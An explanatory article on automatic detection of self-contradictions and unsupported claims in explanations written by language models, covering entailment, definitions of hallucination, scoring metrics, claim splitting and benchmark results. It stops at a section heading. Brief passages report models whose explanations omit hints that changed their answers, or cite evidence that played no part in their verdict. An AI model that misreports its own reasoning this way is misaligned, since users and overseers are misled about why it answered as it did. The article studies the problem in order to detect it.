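# Detecting self-contradiction and unsupported claims in explanations written by language models

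## What counts as a self-contradiction or an unsupported claim

Language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, often give reasons along with their answers. A fact-checking model may return the verdict "false" with two sentences of justification, and a model that screens loan applications may add a paragraph on why it rejected one. An explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for a verdict, answer or decision. The source is the input that the explanation should be based on, such as a news article or a passage that a search system retrieved. Sometimes the source is only the question. A claim is a single statement in the explanation that a reader can check on its own.

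Researchers have built automatic detectors for two kinds of error in explanations written by language models. A self-contradiction is a pair of claims in the same explanation that cannot both be true. An unsupported claim is one that neither appears in the source nor follows from it; many papers call this hallucination. An unsupported claim that cannot be true if the source is true is called a source contradiction.

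Fact-checking is the simplest example. In *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) trained models to read a statement and a news article, then write a verdict with a justification. They paid 41 crowd workers to judge 2,621 of the results. Among other things, the workers decided whether each explanation contradicted itself, contradicted the article, or contained information absent from the article. Some failures were obvious. Given the statement that Britain is the world's third largest military power, a model trained on search-engine snippets instead of full articles wrote: "This is based on military spending, not military spending." The same model called it untrue that lockdowns would end once healthy people stopped getting tested, then repeated the statement as fact.

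Most cases are less obvious, and a small invented one is easier to take apart. The source is a report of a survey of 1,200 adults, in which 52% were for a plan and 38% against. The statement under check is that three in four adults support the plan. (Fact-checkers call this a claim too; "checked statement" avoids the confusion.) The model's explanation runs:

1. The statement is false, since only 52% supported the plan.
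2. The survey covered 1,200 adults across twelve regions.
3. Most respondents opposed the plan.

The verdict is right and the text reads smoothly enough, yet two of the three sentences are faulty, each in its own way.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Sorting the claims requires three terms from natural language inference, the task of determining how one text (the premise) bears on another (the hypothesis). The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. They contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Otherwise the relation is neutral, and the hypothesis may be true or false given the premise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used plainer words for these relations when they built a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs with crowd workers, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Given a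 photo caption about two dogs running through a field, a worker had to write one caption that was definitely true (there are animals outdoors), one that might be true (puppies are running to catch a stick) and one that was definitely false (the pets are sitting on a couch).

A statement can entail another without being entailed by it. If 52% of respondents supported the plan, then more than half did, but we can't infer the 52% figure from "more than half".

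There is less agreement on how strongly the premise must support the hypothesis. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the guidelines of an early series of entailment competitions. Under these guidelines, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use ordinary background knowledge, for example that companies have chief executives. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, sets a stricter rule for labelling contracts, requiring the premise to explicitly guarantee the hypothesis.

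Whether the survey entails that the checked statement is false depends on the rule. The survey covers 1,200 people, and the statement is about adults in general. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about three percentage points and 75% is far outside it, so a typical reader would say that the survey does entail this. Under the contract rule it does not, because nothing in the source guarantees that the sample was random. A fact-checker would presumably want a detector not to flag sentence 1, which is a reason to prefer the looser standard for fact-checking, though a lawyer might well prefer the stricter one.

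Claims that follow from the source without appearing in it need similar care. The two percentages add up to 90, so about a tenth of the respondents took neither side. That claim is supported, even though no sentence in the source mentions these people. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) calls a hypothesis an implied entailment if a reader can reasonably infer it, but only by taking a step that the wording leaves out. People disagree about which claims count as supported. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found that all five of their annotators agreed on only 105 of 225 text pairs.

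Under the strict definition in *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008), two sentences are contradictory if there is no possible world in which both are true. De Marneffe and colleagues preferred a looser definition, that the two sentences are extremely unlikely to be true together, because it matches what people ordinarily mean by contradiction. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory only under the looser definition, since each could have sold the other a boat.

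On either test, two sentences can contradict each other only if they concern the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two. If we always assumed a shared event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. The assumption is usually safe within a single short explanation, though it could easily fail if the explanation draws on two surveys.

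With these terms, the survey explanation comes apart into five claims:

| Claim | Relation to the source | Relation to the other claims |
|---|---|---|
| The checked statement is false (sentence 1) | Entailed, on the looser standard | Consistent |
| 52% supported the plan (sentence 1) | Entailed | Contradicts sentence 3 |
| The survey covered 1,200 adults (sentence 2) | Entailed | Consistent |
| The survey covered twelve regions (sentence 2) | Neutral, so unsupported | Consistent |
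| Most respondents opposed the plan (sentence 3) | Contradiction | Contradicts sentence 1 |

If 52% supported the plan, at most 48% can have opposed it, so sentences 1 and 3 cannot both be true of the same survey. A reader can see this without checking the source. Similarly, the annotators for *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) needed no outside knowledge to label self-contradictions, but they had to search the internet thoroughly to label whether the contradictory information was verifiable. Sentence 3 also contradicts the source, in which 38% opposed the plan.

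"Twelve regions" is different because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The pollsters may well have worked in twelve regions, and the model may have picked up the number from its training data. The rest of sentence 2 is sound, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that only this detail is unsupported.

A contradiction can also involve more than two claims. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, a 2020 paper on checking health news, defines an explanation as locally coherent if no two of its sentences contradict each other. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) extends this to any set of propositions in the explanation, which covers some arithmetic errors that the pairwise definition misses. Suppose an explanation gives 52% for a plan, 38% against and 15% undecided. Any two of these figures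 are compatible, but all three add up to 105%.

Self-contradiction and lack of support are related but distinct. If a consistent source strictly entails every claim in an explanation, the explanation cannot contradict itself, because all its claims are true whenever the source is true. A self-contradiction is therefore a sign that at least one claim lacks support, although it doesn't show which one. But an explanation can contain unsupported claims without contradicting itself. If sentence 1 were "only 45% supported the plan", the explanation would be consistent but would contradict the source twice.

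### Support, truth and faithfulness

Papers on these errors often do not distinguish between three questions: whether the source supports a claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

A claim can be true but unsupported, or supported but false, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*. The claim that the pollsters worked in twelve regions is unsupported even if they did, and the figure in sentence 1 is supported even if the newspaper misprinted 62% as 52%. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if the source neither confirms nor refutes it. They add that extrinsic hallucinations are sometimes correct, and can even be helpful as background.

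The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted from unsupported claims towards false ones. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) applies the word to any part of a summary that the input document does not support. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve it for wrong answers that express no doubt. They audited papers with the word in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

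Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition, as an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open-ended question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should declare a reference world, meaning the body of facts against which a claim counts as true, false or unknown, and a rule for which information takes precedence in a conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world.

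This definition settles the Holmes case once somebody has chosen the reference world, but it is awkward for the survey. If the article is the reference world, "twelve regions" is unknown and therefore not a hallucination. It would count as one under the 2020 definition and under the question that Feher and colleagues put to their crowd workers. Two detectors could therefore disagree about the sentence and both be right by their own definitions. The term "unsupported content" leaves less room for such disagreement.

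Whether an explanation describes how the model actually reached its answer is a separate question, often obscured because "faithfulness" has two meanings. In work on text generation the word means that the input supports the text, while in work on model reasoning it means that the explanation accurately reflects the process behind the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) records both senses.

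Suppose the fact-checking model had learned that most checked statements are false, answered "false" on that basis, and only then found a figure to cite. This is plausible, since the verdicts that Feher and colleagues could sort into categories were heavily skewed towards false. The source would support the 52% figure, but the figure would have played no part in the verdict. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the same point about citations. A model that can answer without a document that Berlin is the capital of Germany may still cite one that agrees, and the citation will look the same as if the model had used the document to produce the answer.

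Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests. In a common one, described by Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers insert a word into the input, and if the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests only compare outputs with other outputs and never examine the computation that links them. Tests on outputs can still reveal large omissions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions given to 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

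Faithfulness in this sense does not guarantee a right answer either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can get the answer wrong and report its bad reasoning accurately.

Detectors of self-contradiction and unsupported content check whether an explanation is consistent with itself and supported by its source. They can show that an explanation contains a falsehood only when two of its claims strictly contradict each other, because at least one must then be false. Finding no problems does not guarantee that the explanation is true. For example, an explanation consisting only of sentence 1 contains no self-contradiction and, on the looser standard, nothing unsupported. It would still be false if the article had misprinted the figure, and incomplete if the article went on to describe a second poll with a different result. It might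 also have nothing to do with the computation that produced the verdict.

### Scoring a yes/no detector

A detector is any automatic method that flags an explanation or a claim as containing an error. Researchers score it against reference labels, usually human verdicts on the same items. If an error counts as the "positive" case, each item falls under one of four outcomes:

- True positive (TP): the item contains an error and the detector flags it.
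- False positive (FP): the item is clean and the detector flags it anyway.
- False negative (FN): the item contains an error and the detector passes it.
- True negative (TN): the item is clean and the detector passes it.

A detector's score depends on the unit it judges. The survey explanation is one faulty item if the detector judges whole explanations, but two faulty items out of five if it judges individual claims. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores across such units.

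Plain accuracy, the share of items that the detector gets right, is a poor guide when errors are rare. In the data of Feher and colleagues, 135 of the 2,621 explanations carried the label "self-contradiction", so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Most papers therefore report one or more of the following:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
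- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an error, and recall is the share of errors that the detector catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed, so a detector that never flags anything gets 0.5. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels, 0 for guessing and −1 for complete disagreement. It uses all four outcomes (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), and Feher and colleagues chose it because their classes were very unequal in size.

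One detector can get very different scores on different metrics, as an example with a similar share of errors shows. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 explanations contain a self-contradiction, and a detector flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 clean ones. Its recall is 0.80 and its balanced accuracy is 0.85, but its precision is only 40/135, or 0.30, so about seven in ten flags are false. F1 is 0.43 and MCC is 0.45. Both would change with the prevalence, the share of explanations that contain the error, even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. Plain accuracy is 0.895, which is worse than the 0.95 a detector would get by never flagging anything.

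F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If clean explanations are the positive class, the same predictions yield an F1 of 0.94 instead of 0.43. Swapping the classes does not change balanced accuracy or MCC.

Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A user can't tell from a high AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

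## Checking each claim against the source

An automatic checker can look for unsupported content much as an editor would. It splits the explanation into claims, tests each claim against the source, and combines the results into one verdict.

The invented scores below show how a checker might estimate the probability that the article entails each of the five claims in the survey explanation.

| Claim | Score | Above 0.5? |
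|---|---|---|
| It is false that three in four adults support the plan | 0.91 | Yes |
| 52% supported the plan | 0.99 | Yes |
| The survey covered 1,200 adults | 0.98 | Yes |
| The survey covered twelve regions | 0.06 | No |
| Most respondents opposed the plan | 0.01 | No |

The checker flags this explanation if one failed claim is enough, but passes it with a score of 0.59 if it averages the claim scores. The verdict therefore depends on how the checker combines the scores as well as on their quality.

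### Splitting the explanation

The simplest way to split an explanation is into sentences, but one sentence often makes several claims, like the sentence about 1,200 adults across twelve regions. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) studied biographies written by three commercial systems and found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. They therefore split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that convey one piece of information each. A language model did the first split, and human annotators corrected it. A ChatGPT biography of about 155 words yielded 35 atomic facts on average.

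Short statements easily lose the context that gives them their meaning. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) cites an atomic fact that FActScore extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty: "His notable film credits include The Game." Nobody can check this without knowing who "his" refers to. One remedy is to repair the claim after splitting. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and a rule then replaces the pronoun with his name. To prevent the problem instead, VERISCORE's splitter receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes claims that can stand alone. It also skips advice, opinions and fiction, which no source could confirm. Human raters compared its claims with those of SAFE, an earlier splitter that extracts everything, and preferred SAFE in only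 26 of 360 judgements.

Losing a qualifier can do more damage than losing a name, because the remaining claim still looks complete. Suppose an explanation correctly reports that 61% of respondents under 30 opposed the plan. If the splitter turns this into "61% of respondents opposed the plan", the checker will find a contradiction that wasn't in the explanation. Some statements have no obvious place to split. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be kept for serious misconduct and not used for political disagreements. *TriQua* (2026) describes a splitter that keeps a core statement and attaches its qualifiers as labelled extras. The splitter sometimes attached a qualifier to another qualifier instead of the core, more often in long, abstract sentences.

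A splitter can also cut too finely. From one phrase about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the final score is an average, one statement counts four times, and the trivial claim that the house is a place raises the score. Cutting too coarsely is also a problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that statements with several parts, if left whole, tended to pass when the evidence supported only some of those parts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the checker uses the parts to organise its search for evidence but scores that evidence against the full claim.

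It is unclear whether splitting sentences into atomic facts makes checkers more accurate. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested eight checkers with and without this step. Five improved by up to 1.2 points of balanced accuracy, and three got worse by up to 3.3 points. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points. A typical sentence in their data held two to four atomic facts, so the step also required two to four times as many checks. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) likewise cites mixed results that depend on how strong the checker is.

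Splitting a text into parts seems to help when a long text contains one wrong detail. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker they sell, which splits a text and asks several models questions about each part. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported multi-sentence summaries of news articles, while one of its component models, judging each summary whole, caught 21. The checker got 15 items right that this model got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time. But it was too strict on sentences from Wikipedia. It accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the same component model, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or missed a trivial detail. Even where splitting doesn't improve accuracy, it shows the user which claim failed.

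### Scoring a claim against a source

The standard tool for the second step is an entailment classifier. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which add up to 1. Researchers train it on labelled pairs such as the 570,000 that Bowman and colleagues collected. To check a claim, one supplies the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and flags the claim if the probability of entailment is too low. The other two probabilities can separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention.

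The approach did badly at first. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work in which an off-the-shelf classifier judged whether summaries were consistent with their articles and was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They traced the problem to length, since the classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences but here received whole articles. In one example, a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

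Their method, SummaC, runs the classifier on every pair of an article sentence and a summary sentence. For the same example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
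| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column, on the assumption that one supporting sentence is enough, and averages these to get 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985. A second version uses a small trained layer to compute each column's score from the whole distribution of its values, which makes the result less sensitive to a single outlier.

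Splitting the article into sentences and checking against each one raised the balanced accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary sentence pairs from 56.4% to 70.3% on six summary datasets. But when Laban and colleagues used a classifier that had also been trained on a fact-checking dataset, it scored 72.1% with or without the splitting. Splitting therefore mainly compensated for unsuitable training data, and later methods concentrated on the data.

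AlignScore, from 2023, is one of these. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), its training pairs come from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and scores each sentence of the output against each chunk. It then averages each sentence's best score. A chunk usually holds several sentences, so the classifier can combine facts from neighbouring ones.

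Tang and colleagues built training examples that require such combinations. For each atomic fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, and then a document that mentions both. Leaving one sentence out of the document usually makes the claim unsupported, so the same claim appears in training with documents that support it and nearly identical documents that do not. For a second batch of examples, they deleted one sentence at a time from real documents. They trained their best model, MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 existing entailment pairs. It returns a single score for whether a document supports a claim, and treats contradicted and unmentioned claims alike. If there are several documents, the highest score counts.

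Tang and colleagues assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of texts with human labels for whether a document supports a claim, to compare checkers. It has become the usual benchmark for this task. The first four results below are from 2024 and are mostly of historical interest. The benchmark has grown from ten datasets to eleven since then, so small differences between older and newer results mean little.

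| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 67.9% | Tang and colleagues |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | Tang and colleagues |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7% | Tang and colleagues |
| GPT-4, prompted for a verdict | Undisclosed | 75.3% | Tang and colleagues |
| MiniCheck, larger version | 7 billion | 77.4% | Rao and colleagues |
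| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% | Rao and colleagues |
| Nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% | Hobbs and Hinson |

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a model of the same name that is small enough to run on modest hardware. The model writes a short rationale before its verdict, and a version trained to give the verdict alone scored only 57.5%. Part of ThinknCheck's lead over MiniCheck may come from its training data, which Rao and colleagues took from the benchmark's own development examples. On scientific claims from a different dataset, ThinknCheck scored 64.7%, well above MiniCheck's 50% but far below its own 78% on the benchmark.

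The order of the five best published systems on the benchmark's leaderboard is close to meaningless. In mid-November 2026 they were within one point of each other, while the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore was about two points wide. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The leading systems all scored around 90% on one dataset of reasoning steps and around 60% on a dataset of answers to questions written by experts. Anyone checking expert-level explanations should probably expect results closer to 60%.

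Checkers that need little computing power still do poorly on long documents. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters on an ordinary laptop. Their data came from a benchmark for which ChatGPT had written plausible but wrong answers, dialogue turns and summaries. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.795 on answers and 0.713 on dialogue, but only 0.567 on summaries, which is close to chance. This was largely because the classifier received only the first 800 characters of each document, while the median document had 3,458. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the AUROC to 0.629. At 3,200 characters it fell to 0.577, because most inputs were now longer than the model's configured maximum. Splitting the documents into chunks and the summaries into sentences, as in SummaC, raised the AUROC to 0.683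 but required about twenty times as many runs of the classifier.

*Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to improve the results of an existing classifier. The method maps both entailment and contradiction between source and output, then adjusts the predictions using relations within each text. The paper reports a gain of five percentage points over other methods that need no training.

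### Combining the scores

Write *E(i, j)* for the probability that passage *i* of the source entails claim *j*. The score of a claim is its best score over all passages:

s(j) = max over i of E(i, j)

For an explanation with *n* claims, the two usual ways of combining the scores are:

- Minimum: S = min(s(1), s(2), …, s(n))
- Mean: S = (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)) / n

In the survey example, the minimum is 0.01 and the mean is 0.59. Min and colleagues first mark each claim as supported by the source or not, then take the mean, which is the share of claims that are supported. That share is 3/5 here.

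An explanation contains unsupported content if at least one of its claims is unsupported, so it makes sense to use the lowest claim score as the score for the whole explanation. But claim scores can be wrong, and each additional claim adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and that these errors are independent. An explanation with ten supported claims passes only if all ten pass, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the checker wrongly flags about 40% of such explanations. In general, if *a* is the false-alarm rate per claim, the share of clean explanations with *n* claims that get flagged is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

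| False alarms per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 35 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 83% |
| 11% | 44% | 69% | 98% |
| 18% | 63% | 86% | Over 99% |

A rate of 5% is optimistic for current systems. In the test by Hobbs and Hinson, GauntletScore wrongly rejected an average of 18% of supported claims across the eleven datasets, and one of its component models rejected 11%. The last column corresponds roughly to a ChatGPT biography split into atomic facts. A checker would have to wrongly reject only about 0.5% of supported claims to keep false alarms on ten-claim explanations down to 5%.

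Treating false alarms as independent is a simplification. A long or oddly worded source may cause several false alarms in the same explanation, which concentrates them in fewer explanations. In the extreme case, where the false alarms on ten claims always occur together, the checker would flag only 5% of clean explanations. Real checkers presumably fall between 5% and 40%.

The mean has the opposite weakness. One noisy score hardly changes it, but in a long text, one real error hardly changes it either. In the SummaC example, one unsupported sentence out of three lowered the mean to 0.67. If nine claims score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the mean is 0.89, so a threshold of 0.8 would catch the error in the short text but miss it in the long one. The mean also weights every claim equally. In the survey explanation, the stray detail about twelve regions lowers the mean as much as the statement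 that most respondents opposed the plan, which gets the survey's result backwards.

The mean usually scores higher than the minimum on benchmarks. Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the mean and 68.8% with the minimum. Faujdar and Kadvani got an AUROC of 0.683 with the mean and 0.633 with the minimum, although the minimum had a slightly higher F1. Noise in the claim scores would explain this. Another possible reason is that human labels for whole explanations are themselves closer to a mean than to a strict rule.

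A checker can also reduce false alarms before it combines the results for individual claims. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two of its models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it accepted 82.5% of the supported ones and caught 77.5% of the unsupported ones. Its strictest component alone accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. For a human reviewer, a list of the claims that failed is probably more useful than either kind of overall score, because a false alarm on one claim then takes only a minute to check and doesn't cause the whole explanation to be rejected.

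### Testing citations by hiding them

Some explanations cite numbered passages of evidence, and a wrong citation can mislead a reader even if the sentence is true. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, devised a test for wrong citations. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 write explanations with citations for 100 statements from PolitiHop, a collection of political fact-checks with numbered evidence. Each model wrote one explanation from passages that people had selected and one from passages that it had selected itself.

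The researchers then picked one passage and deleted every citation of it from the explanation. Annotators read the passage and the explanation and marked the sentences that ought to cite it. F1 was 1 if they marked exactly the sentences that had originally cited it, and 0 if they marked only other sentences. Xing and colleagues recruited 68 crowd workers, and five of them judged each statement.

GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.63 on passages that people had selected and 0.74 on those it had selected itself. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 and 0.53, and LLaMA2 scored 0.49 on both. These models are old, and newer ones may well cite more accurately, but the test does not depend on the model.

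Xing and colleagues also tested whether models could replace the annotators. Two entailment classifiers agreed poorly with the human choices, with Krippendorff's alpha values of 0.34 and 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4 reached 0.65, and the other language models between 0.51 and 0.59. The classifiers were at a disadvantage because they had to judge each sentence alone, while the language models received the whole explanation. A sentence that begins "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam" makes little sense without the one before it, which is the lost-pronoun problem again. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, saw no benefit when they rewrote sentences to stand alone before checking them, perhaps because their sources made it easy to guess what a sentence was about.

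With GPT-4 as annotator, the researchers could hide the citations of every passage in turn. By this measure, only 31% of GPT-4's explanations cited accurately throughout when people had selected the evidence, and 9% when GPT-4 had selected it. These percentages are not very reliable, because they were 66% and 35% with GPT-3.5 as annotator. The advantage of human selection is also less certain than it looks. Human annotators, who judged one passage per explanation, scored GPT-4's explanations higher when GPT-4 had selected the evidence. GPT-4 also selected about five passages per statement, while people selected about three, and more passages mean more chances of a wrong citation, as with the minimum rule.

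The test shows whether a citation is in the right place, but not whether the source supports the claim. An annotator would match "most respondents opposed the plan" to a passage reporting that most supported it, because both concern the same survey result.

### Support that takes several steps

Taking the best score over passages assumes that each true claim has a single passage that supports it. Suppose the article gives the 52% in one paragraph and the 38% in another. The claim that a tenth of respondents took neither side follows from the two paragraphs together but from neither alone, so a checker that scores paragraphs separately will flag it.

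The same limitation can cause a checker to miss an error. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a summary states that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they call beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. Finding the mistake requires reading one speaker's argument together with the other's reply. MiniCheck's training examples were meant to teach this within a document. The problem remains across documents because the method still relies on the best single document. The benchmark is unlikely to reveal this, since none of its original datasets required a checker to combine evidence from several documents.

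Small checkers also have trouble with arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the correct answer and half with a plausible wrong one. The problem text served as the source, so the checker had to solve the problem to tell whether the text supported the claim. MiniCheck was right 51.3% of the time and ThinknCheck 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Additional training on scientific and mathematical examples raised ThinknCheck's accuracy to 61%. Current large models do arithmetic at this level easily, so the weakness is in small checkers, not automatic checking in general. It still matters for checking explanations, because many of them rely on percentages and totals.

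Simple rules for numbers are a poor substitute. GauntletScore includes one that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Hobbs and Hinson found that it caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule can easily reject a correct calculation. If an article gives shares of 52% and 38%, for example, a claim can correctly put the remainder at "about a tenth" even though the article never states that figure.

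### True statements that the source lacks

A checker may flag correct background information, since a true claim can still be unsupported by the source. Laban and colleagues accepted this because the summarisers of the time were usually wrong when they added something. But explanations often need background. A note on the survey's margin of error would make the explanation more useful, but a strict checker would flag it.

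The natural remedy is to check claims against a wider source. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, and Song and colleagues checked claims against up to ten Google results each. Neither source can settle every claim. When human annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive, because the results did not mention some part of the claim or did not connect its parts. Wikipedia has gaps too. In a sample of 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, Min and colleagues found seven that were marked that way mostly because a page did not mention something it should have mentioned if the fact were true. Such an omission is reasonable evidence against a major film role but weak evidence against a minor one.

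How to treat a flagged claim therefore depends on the purpose of the check. A lawyer who wants a summary to contain only what is in the contract can treat every flag as an error. A fact-checking organisation would do better to separate claims that contradict the source from claims the source doesn't mention, and to look up the unmentioned ones. MiniCheck and ThinknCheck return only "supported" or "unsupported", so they cannot distinguish between the two.

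### Sources that disagree

The source so far has been consistent, but search results often contradict each other. Suppose a second article reports a poll in which 44% supported the plan and 51% opposed it. The first article still supports the claim "most adults support the plan," so a checker that uses only the highest score from any article passes it, and the reader never learns about the second poll.

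Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, address this by keeping the documents apart. Their method splits a response into claims, and a language model labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. If *D⁺* is the number of documents that support a claim and *D⁻* the number that contradict it, the two scores are:

- ConflictScore-Count: the share of claims for which D⁺ and D⁻ are both at least 1
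- ConflictScore-Ratio: the average over claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

The claim about most adults affects both scores because it counts as conflicting and has a ratio of 1/2. Lower is better for both scores. The ratio can be misleading, because a claim that every document contradicts gets the maximum of 1 even though the documents agree with one another.

A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as support, which rewards careful wording. Both articles would support the claim "Polls disagree on whether most adults support the plan", for example. But if the splitter produces a separate claim for each poll, each claim gives only one poll's result and may count as conflicting, even though the explanation was fair. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect that this affected one of their own experiments, in which three models wrote reports from conflicting passages. Between 50% and 56%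 of the claims conflicted with some passage and agreed with another, and detailed instructions to attribute every view made little difference.

On 2,293 claims with sets of documents, Gemini-3.5-Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it flagged were correct. The researchers examined 50 errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the benchmark's labels, such as outdated answers. Another 11 involved a document that contradicted itself, such as an article that first cites experts who believe cats can read human emotions and then concludes that there is no evidence for it. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every claim has to be compared with every document.

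ConflictScore can show that sources disagree, but it gives a conspiracy website as much weight as a government office. In one test, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After receiving a report of the conflicts in its search results, it switched to the wrong answer because most of the pages claimed that chewing was illegal. Overall, though, such reports raised the accuracy of four models on a test of common misconceptions by one to four points.

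When sources disagree, fully supported claims can also contradict each other. If two polls conflict, an explanation could state that most adults support the plan and, a few sentences later, that most oppose it. A checker that uses each claim's best score across documents would pass both, because a poll supports each one. Only comparing the two claims with each other would reveal the contradiction.

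## Finding a contradiction inside one explanation

Comparing an explanation's claims with each other requires only the explanation. A detector can run an entailment classifier on pairs of sentences, or a language model can check the whole text for contradictions.

### Comparing every pair of sentences

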